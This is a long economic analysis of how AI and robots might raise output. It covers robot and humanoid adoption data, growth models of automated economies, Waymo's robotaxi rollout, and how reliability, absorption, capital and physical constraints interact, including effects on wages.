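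The International Federation of Robotics expects 806,000 industrial robot installations in 2029, which would be steady growth. Manufacturers worldwide have 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, and those in South Korea have 1,066, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026). If the stock keeps growing by 9 percent a year and employment stays constant, the world will take about 23 years to reach South Korea's current level. Sales of service robots for businesses are growing faster. They rose by 24 percent to almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

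Humanoid shipments are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts that year's installations at 16,000, while IDC (2026), another market research firm, counted more than 18,000. IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Counterpoint figures of 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone and more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

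Counts of humanoid robot shipments are unreliable. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three for the first half of 2026. One firm counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint counted 22,000, while a Chinese industry group claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000. The counts may differ partly because each group defines "humanoid" differently.

Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 60 percent of shipments were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and about 19 percent were for service and guiding visitors. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. Factories install that many ordinary industrial robots in less than three days. In the third quarter,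 most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, and a Counterpoint analyst said that factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

The robots do some paid work, though most of it is simple and repetitive. The table separates this work from trials and demonstrations. Most of the results come from the companies that make the robots.

| Work | Reported result | Setting |
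|---|---|---|
| Unloading boxes (Boston Dynamics) | Over 99% reliable | Paid work in warehouses |
| Folding towels (DYNA Robotics) | 99% accepted | Paid work for 10 businesses |
| Loading metal parts (Figure at BMW) | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Pilot with one task |
| Separating fabric (Aitu) | 97% success | Factory trial with one fabric |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | 95% accuracy, a quarter of human speed | One-hour demonstration |
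| Household tasks (Figure) | 56% success | Test in 30 unfamiliar homes |

The first two results and the parcel demonstration come from Rivière and Denain, and the fabric trial from Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that BMW had to install extra safety barriers for its pilot. The robot in that pilot loaded about 72 parts an hour. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that carmakers publish almost no comparable figures for people, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that is fast. No one has shown publicly that humanoids on an assembly line pay for themselves, though Aitu estimates that its robot would do so in about 18 months at its current efficiency.

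### What a robot costs

Prices for humanoid robots vary so much that an average would mean little. The cheapest costs less than \$1,600, but its makers designed it for interaction rather than industrial work, according to the South African news site Daily Maverick. The Chinese company Unitree sells its small G1 for about \$13,500. 1X charges \$20,000 for a home robot that may need remote help from a person, and Figure's humanoid costs about \$130,000.

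Purchase price may not be the main cost of robot labour. A \$130,000 robot that worked 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for five years would cost \$4.33 an hour. If it worked at 40 percent of human speed, that would be about \$11 for each hour of human work it replaced. A technician who earned \$40 an hour and looked after ten robots would add another \$10. Halving the robot's price would therefore save less than having each technician look after 30 robots.

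### Ten times the output with human hands

AI may be able to raise physical output before robots are good enough to replace people. Davidson and Hadshar describe an "industrial explosion" in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace those workers and build more robots. In the third, nanotechnology takes over, using tiny machines that assemble things from atoms or molecules. These should reproduce faster than larger machines, much as bacteria multiply faster than mice.

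In the first stage, a builder might wear a camera and headphones while an AI tells her what to do next and notices mistakes as she makes them. The AI would also plan deliveries and coordinate the trades on the site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Every worker performs like the best workers | 2 |
| Every firm is run like the best firms | 3 |
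| Office workers move to manual work | 2 |

These factors multiply to 12, which they round down to 10. For the first factor, they cite a study of mostly manual jobs in which a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times as much as the mean. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, about the top one in 750, would produce 1.6 times as much, and another study suggests 1.9. Because this stage needs no new robots, they think it could happen "quite quickly". They don't say how many years it would take, so a tenfold rise within a few years is an optimistic reading.

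The factors probably overlap, because the best firms produce more partly by hiring the best workers. They may also have better equipment, which an AI cannot supply through headphones. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using a smaller gap between firms than between workers. If the factors were 1.5, 2 and 1.5, their product would be only 4.5.

A shortage of tools and machines could also limit the gain. The two factors for workers amount to four times as much labour, but four times as many bricklayers cannot all work with the same number of cranes. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour replaces capital, average 0.3. At that value, if labour earns two-thirds of income, four times as much labour raises output by only about 55 percent. With the threefold gain from better management, output rises less than fivefold in total until firms build more equipment.

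Organisations and laws could also slow this stage, since workers may refuse to wear cameras all day. Many accountants would take a long time to become roofers, and some would never manage it.

### Robots that build robots

Once AI-directed robots can do all physical work, they can also make more robots, and the important number is the stock's doubling time. The stock of industrial robots most recently doubled in about six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much faster it could double if AI did all the cognitive work but the machines were no better than today's.

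One estimate of how quickly automated factories could multiply starts by comparing the value factories add with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added about \$2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with \$5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output had been new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in about two years. That figure is too optimistic because human workers currently account for roughly half the cost, but automated factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by another factor of two to four. The final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

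Their second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about \$40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, twice as productively as the average person, would do \$240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of \$100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and fast growth requires new factories, which usually take one or two years to build. Accounting for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one year.

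Both methods assume a robot that doesn't exist. Working 20 hours a day at 40 percent of human speed, it would do about \$40,000 of work a year and pay back its price in two and a half years. Davidson and Hadshar are cautious about their result. Their main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but the appendix concludes with "a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up after that, because manufacturing usually gets cheaper as manufacturers produce more. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the number of robots grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years if it doubled once a year. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss weekly doubling, and the limits that natural resources might set, in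 the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* But a single kind of machine that stays slow to build could slow the production of all the others, and Davidson and Hadshar do not model this.

### Growth when machines do all the work

A simple formula gives the growth rate of an economy in which machines replace all labour. Each machine produces some output every year, and people save part of that output and turn it into more machines. Meanwhile some old machines wear out. If output stays in proportion to the stock of machines, both grow at the rate

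$$g = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people save, $Y/K$ is yearly output per unit of capital, and $\delta$ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. With a saving rate of 25 percent, output equal to a third of capital, and depreciation of 5 percent, the economy grows by

$$0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.05 \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 percent a year. At that rate output takes 21 years to double. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth, even with no workers left to run short of.

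Binder's estimate is about twenty times faster. He used US government tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and a method of John von Neumann's to calculate how fast an economy could expand if machines did all the work and all output went into further growth. He found that output could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people reinvest only half of the output, it doubles in 20 months.

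Binder attributes the difference from today's growth mainly to reinvestment, since people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. But reinvestment alone does not seem to explain the whole difference under the simple formula.

| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 50% | 1/3 | 11.7% | 6.3 years |
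| 100% | 1/3 | 28.3% | 2.8 years |
| 25% | 1.1 | 22.5% | 3.4 years |
| 50% | 1.1 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 1.1 | 105% | 1 year |

The last two rows nearly match Binder's results, but they require each unit of capital to produce more than three times as much as in the first row. This is more plausible than it sounds, because much of today's capital is houses, offices and roads, which do not make machines. Factories already produce more per unit of capital, about 0.48 by Davidson and Hadshar's figures. Running them for twice as many hours would bring that close to 1, though they would wear out faster. With depreciation at 15 percent, the economy in the last row would still double in little more than a year, but the one in the first row would shrink.

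Capital is thus a constraint at two stages. Today AI companies are short of chips and power, a shortage they can ease within years by building more. In a fully automated economy, growth depends on how much output people are willing to reinvest instead of consuming. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high, but voters might prefer to reinvest less and have better homes and shorter queues for care.

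His fast growth rate would also take time to reach. He estimates that after an AI that can do all human work arrives, total production would take several years to double, because the economy would start with few autonomous robots and too few machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

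Machines may remain unable to do some tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. The weak-link formula gives a much lower figure, about 3.6 times, because it keeps the number of people doing the remaining tasks fixed. Which estimate is closer depends on how quickly the freed workers can learn those tasks, which could take days for packing boxes but would take years for surgery.

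### Permits, land and clinical trials

Some delays would remain even if robots were free. Suppose a factory takes a year to get its permits and another year to build. Robots that build ten times as fast would cut the total from 24 months to about 13, and even faster robots could not cut it below 12.

Such waits slow an automated economy but need not stop its growth. In the fastest row of the table, new capacity starts producing after one year. Output would double every 1.4 years instead of every year if the wait were two years, every 1.8 years if it were three, and every 2.5 years if it were five. If people reinvested half of the output and waited five years for each new factory, output would double every 3.7 years.

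A legislature can shorten legal delays, and Binder argues that it would have strong reasons to. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another, and a country that refused them would fall behind those that allowed them. This competitive pressure applies to goods that people can ship, but a hospital or a block of flats has to stand where its users are, so robots that build one would still be subject to local planning decisions.

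Land is also fixed in place. If land makes up 40 percent of the price of a city flat, free construction would lower the price by at most 60 percent, and buyers with more money would probably bid up the price of land. Raw materials worry Binder less. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much higher costs would do little to slow growth. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and he expects that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

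Experiments take time for physical reasons that no change in the law can remove. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and a farmer testing a new wheat has to wait for the harvest. More robots can run more independent experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on the result of another has to wait for it.

Adding patients can shorten some of the waiting in a clinical trial, but not all of it. Suppose researchers need to see 300 heart attacks among the participants to judge whether a drug prevents them. With ten times as many patients, they would reach that number in roughly a tenth of the time. But if the drug damages the liver only after four years of use, a trial of any size will need at least four years to detect the damage.

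## Do the four bottlenecks bind one after another?

The claimed order rests on three premises: the constraints are separable, only one binds at a time, and each eases independently of the others. Self-driving taxis are the best case for testing these premises because the industry has run into most of the constraints, and companies and regulators publish unusually detailed records of permits, fleets and crashes.

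### Robotaxis since 2004

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, grew out of a Stanford University team that entered driverless-car races held by the American military's research agency. It now runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States.

| Period | What happened | What mainly held it back |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | Stanford's cars competed in races | Driving ability |
| 2009–2016 | Google spent \$1.1 billion by 2015; Nevada licensed a test car in 2012 | Driving ability |
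| 2017–2020 | Waymo tested cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix, then opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 | Driving ability |
| 2021–2023 | Waymo's staff rode driverless in San Francisco from March 2022; the company applied for its last California permit that December and got it in August 2023 | Regulatory approval |
| 2024 to March 2026 | Weekly paid rides doubled in a year to 500,000, on just over 3,000 cars | Vehicles and local operations |
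| Rest of 2026 | About 4,000 cars in 15 cities; Waymo stopped freeway rides twice | Vehicles, approval or driving ability, depending on the place |

Money does not appear in the last column. In 2018 Waymo ordered up to 20,000 Jaguars and Alphabet announced plans for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but the fleet had only just passed 3,000 by the end of 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). Software that could drive safely was scarcer than cars or money. Tesla's record supports this. It builds more than a million cars a year, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million robotaxis by 2020. By October 2026 Texas, its main market, had authorised 811 of its cars to drive themselves.

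However, Waymo had a rich parent in Alphabet, which reportedly provided \$13 billion of the \$16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026. Waymo's history is therefore a poor guide to companies that ran out of money before their cars were good enough.

The main constraint on driverless cars moved from driving ability to approval, and then to vehicles. If approval counts as organisational absorption and vehicles as a physical constraint, this roughly matches the last three steps of the claimed order. But the stages overlapped. Nevada changed its law in 2012, eight years before Waymo offered the public a driverless service. Driving ability has also become a constraint again on harder roads. Waymo began offering freeway rides to some riders in November 2025, stopped all freeway rides from May to July 2026, and stopped them again in November after California barred driverless cars from its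 freeways.

### Different constraints in different cities

Comparing Waymo's growth across cities comes close to the growth-diagnostics test, because its software and finances are much the same everywhere. If it grows faster in one city than another, the reason is probably local. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to let it in, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Officials there cite traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs, and fewer crashes would not address either concern.

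Approval no longer limits Waymo in Denver. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the company opened there, in San Diego and in Tampa in September 2026, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. But Denver had only dozens of cars, according to Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had more than 2,600 between them, about two-thirds of the fleet. Counting cities therefore overstates how far robotaxis have spread, much as counting firms that use AI overstates how far AI has spread.

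Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will pay for them partly with \$5 billion of new debt (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If all of that debt went to the 16,000 extra cars, it would cover more than \$300,000 per car, so money does not seem to be short. Getting the cars and running them is harder. A bigger fleet also needs remote staff to help cars that block traffic, and depot workers to clean and charge them (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

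In February Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, predicted more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. At the current rate of about 125 weekly rides per car, that would take 8,000 cars, which is also Waymo's reported target for December. Waymo would have to add 4,000 cars in ten weeks, after taking most of a year to add the previous 1,000. In mid-November a spokesperson still put weekly rides at over half a million. Weekly driverless miles had risen by about half since the spring, though, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

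Driving ability probably no longer keeps Waymo off most city streets. Over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's own data show 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95 percent figure is less certain because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

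An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles (ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). In Austin, Waymo's rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police was 4 percent higher than the human rate, though on a small sample. Some critics say the average human-driven car is older and less well equipped, so automatic emergency braking may explain part of Waymo's advantage.

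Waymo's published comparison does not cover freeways, so it cannot show whether California was right to bar driverless cars from them. The insurers' researchers also warned that the current crash reporting system is not good enough to monitor robotaxis on a large scale. A car may become reliable before regulators can confirm it, in which case the delay would be partly a reliability problem and partly an absorption problem.

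### Four kinds of work

Different kinds of work seem to be at different points in the claimed order.

| Work | What seems to bind now | Evidence | Likely next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Review, testing and deciding what to build (absorption, partly reliability) | Much more code, few more releases | Users' time to try new programs |
| Customer service | Reliability on unusual requests | Klarna went back to hiring people | Authority for AI to pay refunds and change accounts |
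| Drug development | Time in clinical trials (physical) | Early trials took much longer than AI-assisted design | Regulatory review |
| Construction | Manual work (physical) | Robots mostly repeat one task in a fixed place | Permits and land |

Customer service suits chatbots in some ways, because many questions repeat and the work is all text and speech. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

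In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot was taking calls. It withdrew the plan in August, after the staff union reported that call volumes were rising, and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed.

Klarna kept its assistant for routine chats, so the problem was probably the assistant's reliability on the rest. The bank's mistake looks more like bad planning, although a poor bot could also have caused some of the extra calls. Both companies used older models than today's, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability on airline customer service has improved moderately since 2024. We can also learn little from two reversals about how many other firms cut staff and were satisfied with the result.

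Errors in customer service are expensive partly because customers often cannot recognise them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 questions a day, and a person costs \$5 per question. A bot costs 50 cents per question and passes 300 of them on to people, so the daily bill falls from \$5,000 to \$2,000. If the bot also gives 50 customers a wrong answer that costs the company \$60 each time, those errors cost \$3,000 a day, which cancels the saving.

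AI has done better as an aid to staff, who can ignore a bad suggestion. In a 2023 study of about 5,000 support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent on average.

Drug development has a different bottleneck, which is clinical trials and review. In early 2021 Insilico Medicine announced that AI had helped it find a target and design a drug candidate for a lung disease in about 18 months. It did not report results from a 71-patient trial until late 2024, and larger trials still had to follow. If a drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials and review, making the laboratory work ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4.

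AI could also shorten the trials by designing better drugs. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Trials would still have to run long enough to detect side effects that appear slowly.

Different things limit these kinds of work, so an economy as a whole probably has no single binding constraint. More reliable AI would help customer service now but do little for construction. The claimed order might still hold within one kind of work, but construction would start at the last step, and capital doesn't seem to be the main limit in any of the four kinds of work.

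### How the constraints affect one another

The bottlenecks also affect one another, which is a bigger problem for the claimed order than overlap. A company can often make a model more reliable by using more computing power, either letting it think for longer or running several attempts and picking the best. But that uses up capacity, so it turns a reliability problem into a shortage of chips. Suppose a data centre can handle 100 million tasks a day with 80 percent success, and that ten times as much computing per task raises success to 95 percent. It would then complete 9.5 million tasks correctly each day instead of 80 million. This is worth doing for legal contracts but not for restaurant recommendations.

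Better reliability also makes reorganising easier. A call centre whose bot fails on three questions in ten has to keep most of its staff, training and shifts, but if the bot failed on only one in a hundred, the centre could redesign the whole department around the few difficult cases. Use in turn improves reliability, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how adoption attracts capital. Better AI raises output, part of the output pays for more computing power and produces more data, and both improve the AI. In the simplest version the strength of this loop is

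$$L = \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T} + \varepsilon_{C,D})$$

where $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ is the percentage by which output rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent. The other two terms are the percentages by which capability rises with 1 percent more training compute and 1 percent more data. Spending on both is assumed to rise in line with output. If $L$ is below one, an initial improvement of 1 percent eventually grows to $1/(1-L)$ percent. If it is above one, the loop keeps accelerating by itself.

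For example, suppose a 1 percent improvement in capability raises output by 0.5 percent and the two terms in brackets add up to 0.8. Then $L$ is 0.4, and the improvement grows to about 1.7 percent. If slow firms cut the effect on output to 0.1 percent, $L$ falls to 0.08 and the improvement grows to only 1.1 percent. Because the steps multiply, one weak step weakens the whole loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the loop can also run through a single AI company's revenue, so it can start without a visible effect on GDP.

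AI could also ease physical constraints by speeding up robot research. But by Amdahl's law, if testing real machines takes half the research time, making the software work instant would only double the pace. The same paper calls such speedups "growth spurts", which stall unless AI also starts to improve the slow part. It also warns that AI could become much better at AI research, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at the work most of the economy pays for.

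When these links are strong, all four constraints can ease together. Waymo's better driving helped it win permits, the permits allowed more miles, the miles brought data and customers, and investors paid for more cars. The same links can work in reverse. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits over the crash and the company's response to it, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country. Cruise lost its capital and its fleet when its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

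Investors' caution can also hide the other constraints. In the four-cap example, the capital cap doubled every year regardless of output. Suppose instead that investors fund next year's output only up to 1.5 times this year's, and the other caps stay the same. Output then runs 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8, 10.1 and 12.9. Capital binds from year 0 to year 4 and physical constraints bind in year 5, while reliability and absorption never bind. In year 3, output is almost a quarter lower than in the original example. An observer would see a capital shortage, although doubt about how fast customers would adopt AI had slowed investment.

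### Rival orders

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress differently, into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Second Thoughts explains that each step depends on the one before, while earlier steps also need feedback from later ones. AlphaZero, a chess program, needed about three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human player, because nothing outside the computer slowed it down. Waymo's cars had to learn on real roads, where some problems were hard to foresee. At one parking lot, for example, idle cars kept honking at each other at night.

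This feedback is the main omission from the four-part order. If developers learn from use how to make AI reliable, they cannot finish that work before absorption begins. Narayanan and Kapoor also account for the limits that societies place, for good reasons, on experiments with people, such as tests of drugs or new economic policies. Those limits do not clearly belong under any of the four constraints.

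Their claim that each round of progress has to wait for wide deployment fits robotaxis less well. A few thousand cars gathered 271 million miles of experience, so developers could learn a great deal without deploying widely. Most of the decades of development went into making the car drive safely. Once it could, Waymo expanded from one metropolitan area to about 15 in six years, although it still carries only a small share of those cities' traffic.

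AI researchers have changed their forecasts of how long deployment will take. Sarma and colleagues report a 69-year gap between machines that can do every task and the full automation of labour, but in a survey one year earlier the gap was 104 years. Forecasts this unstable are weak evidence about which order of bottlenecks is right.

Davidson and Hadshar put cognitive work before physical work. In their first stage, AI directs human workers, and better organisation already loosens the physical constraint, so it may ease earlier than the claimed order suggests. Robotaxis are an exception to both orders. Waymo sold driverless rides to the public two years before ChatGPT's release, so one physical job was automated before most office work. Driving was easier to automate partly because a car does not have to handle objects.

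In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five factors that limit what more intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. He expects these factors to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

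Amodei's list separates legal delays from natural ones, such as the time cells take to grow, whereas the four-part order can put both under physical constraints. The four-part order also has no category for problems that stay unpredictable no matter how capable AI becomes.

The essay, however, assumes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies. Reliability and computing power are therefore mostly absent from the limits it discusses, although both still limit AI in late 2026.

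## What would follow if the order were reversed

Two economies can grow equally fast while different constraints hold them back. Whoever supplies the scarce input earns the most, so the top earners would differ between the two economies. A policy that speeds up growth in one may also do nothing in the other.

### The same output with different winners

Suppose the constraints in the four-cap example swap places. Physical constraints start with a cap of 2, which doubles every year. Absorption starts at 2.8 and grows by 50 percent a year, reliability starts at 4 and grows by 30 percent, and capital starts at 8 and grows by 10 percent. Output is the same as before in every year.

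| Year | Output | What binds in the original order | What binds in the reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Capital | Physical |
| 1 | 4 | Capital | Physical |
| 2 | 6.3 | Reliability | Absorption |
| 3 | 8.8 | Absorption | Reliability |
| 4 | 11.4 | Absorption | Reliability |
| 5 | 12.9 | Physical | Capital |

In year 0, training more electricians would raise output in the reversed economy, where their pay would already be high. It would not raise output in the original economy, because chips are scarce there and their owners collect the high returns. By year 5, the original economy is short of electricians, and the reversed one needs more saving or foreign investment. An observer could not tell the two economies apart from GDP figures alone.

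Reversing the order requires swapping the rates at which the caps ease as well as their starting points. If physical constraints start at 2 but still ease by only 10 percent a year, they limit output throughout. Output is 3.2 in year 5 instead of 12.9, and takes almost 20 years to reach 12.9.

Robots would therefore have to improve faster than AI, and so far they have not. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot cost more than \$100,000 in 1995, and a 2021 publication forecast a price of about \$20,000 in 2025, which would mean halving roughly every 13 years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, which is much faster. But robots would still spread more slowly, because a company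 can copy a finished AI model almost instantly. A complete reversal is therefore unlikely, and partial changes in the order are more plausible.

If physical constraints did bind throughout, wages would depend on which input was scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* considers an essential physical task that machines can never do. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is one, labour keeps a fixed share of income however much computing power the economy has. At the lower elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use, labour's share eventually approaches 100 percent. But *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that if minerals were scarce rather than workers, growth could stall and wages could collapse as automation continues.

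### Firms reorganise before AI is reliable

Output can jump if firms are ready when reliable AI arrives. In the original example, suppose the reliability cap stays at 3 through year 3 and rises to 20 in year 4, when AI becomes accurate enough for firms to stop checking everything. Output is 2 in year 0, 3 in years 1 to 3, and 11.4 in year 4. If firms had started reorganising only in year 4, with an absorption cap of 4, output that year would have been 4.

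Productivity statistics would show almost no sign of such a jump in advance, and might even look bad because of the J-curve. Firms that reorganised early would be taking a risk, since they could not be sure the jump would come in year 4.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models the effect on wages, assuming that AI will eventually be able to do all work, including physical work, given enough computing power. In one version, computing power is plentiful, and firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Employment in that task drops at once, while workers with skills that AI still lacks earn a temporary premium. When AI can do the last of a worker's tasks, the worker's wage falls to what it would cost to do the same work by computer. For example, a translator's wage could fall from \$60 an hour to \$15 almost overnight if the computing for an hour's translation cost \$15.

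Hardly anyone could prepare for this alone, because it would be unclear whose skills AI would master next. Restrepo therefore sees how to help workers share the risk as a central policy question. Income insurance would suit this order better than retraining, which may prepare people for the task that AI takes over next.

Reliability could also remain the last constraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth is limited mainly by what it costs people to verify AI's work, rather than by what it costs to automate the work. If an AI attempt were free and always right, a task that still needed a \$20 check would cost \$20. The scarce workers would be those who can judge the work and are willing to accept liability for it. The paper disagrees with Restrepo's conclusion that an economy with AI this capable would lose little if people stopped working.

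### AI is reliable long before firms adapt

If AI improves much faster than firms reorganise, they leave more and more of its ability unused. New firms could then gain an advantage, but only up to the next constraint. In year 3 of the original example, absorption holds output at 8.8. A new firm with no old routines would reach 9.5, where reliability becomes the limit. If AI were far more reliable, the firm would reach the physical cap of 10.6, 21 percent more than an established firm. In a business with no physical work, such as software, it could reach the capital cap of 16, or 82 percent more.

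Slow adoption gives workers and governments more time to adjust. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* describes three ways in which labour's share of income could fall: layoffs, lower pay and hiring freezes. It predicts that hiring freezes will appear first, but they are the hardest to notice because nobody loses a job. A firm with 100 clerks that loses a tenth of them every year and hires no replacements has 59 left after five years, without laying anyone off.

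New firms could shorten this warning period. If they quickly took customers from established firms, those firms might have to lay off workers, who would then spend less. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* shows how lower spending could reduce other firms' profits and push them to automate faster. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for between 47 and 65 percent of the country's consumer spending, and many of them have office jobs that AI could affect. The paper presents this as a stress test, not a forecast, and new kinds of work could offset the losses.

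### Office work goes first

Kording and Marinescu study what happens to wages if AI automates office work while physical work changes little, as the claimed order implies. They divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything that people could do remotely. The physical sector covers everything else, including surgery and classroom teaching. Total output is

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

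where $P$ and $I$ are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors, $\tau$ is the weight of the physical sector, and $\rho$ sets how easily one output replaces the other. Their baseline value of $\rho$ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so they borrowed an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing.

In the model, AI takes over tasks only in the intelligence sector, and workers can move freely between sectors. In the baseline, the amounts of AI and physical capital stay fixed while the share of intelligence tasks done by AI rises from zero to 100 percent.

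Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. AI that plans a restaurant's menus and food orders makes each cook more valuable. But the former planners may become cooks, and more cooks then share the same number of stoves. The baseline values give the following results, with wages and output starting at 100.

| Share of intelligence tasks done by AI | Wage | Output | Workers in the physical sector |
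|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 18% |
| 30% | 133 | 394 | 60% |
| 50% | 131 | 464 | 71% |
| 90% | 116 | 560 | 93% |
| 100% | 107 | 578 | 100% |

Wages rise by a third at first, then lose most of that gain even though output keeps growing. Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* similarly reports Marinescu's warning that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks. People whose pay rises in the early years might therefore wrongly conclude that automation will keep helping them.

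The fall in wages is much less certain than the table suggests, because Kording and Marinescu chose some of the baseline values to illustrate a rise and fall. These include the weight of the physical sector, which they set at 0.2; at 0.35, wages never fall.

The amount of capital matters too. If AI capital doubles every six months or every two years during a five-year automation, wages don't fall either. But if it doubles every two years and virtual products can easily replace physical ones, wages fall for a time and then recover. Doubling physical capital makes the early rise in wages steeper and their peak higher. Korinek and Suh similarly describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their simulations, wages collapse after a burst of office automation but recover once enough capital has built up, because some tasks still need people.

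The model also assumes that workers can change occupations too easily, since an accountant cannot become an electrician in a week. It leaves out robots that could replace manual workers, which would remove the jobs that office workers are supposed to move into.

### Robots mature before offices reorganise

If robots became good before offices had reorganised around AI, factories and warehouses would change first. The immediate gain in output might be about the same as if offices went first. Under Jones and Tonetti's elasticity and the earlier estimate that on-site work accounts for 32 percent of GDP, unlimited on-site labour and unlimited remote work would each raise output by 18 percent on their own. Whichever came second would raise output by about a third, because the first kind of work would no longer limit output.

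The pressure on wages might be weaker. Kording and Marinescu count about 30 percent of American workers as physical workers. If robots replaced all of them and they all moved into office work, the office workforce would grow by 43 percent. If AI replaced all the office workers instead, the physical workforce would more than triple. But many warehouse workers would struggle to get office jobs, so towns that depend on a factory could suffer severe losses even if the average loss were smaller.

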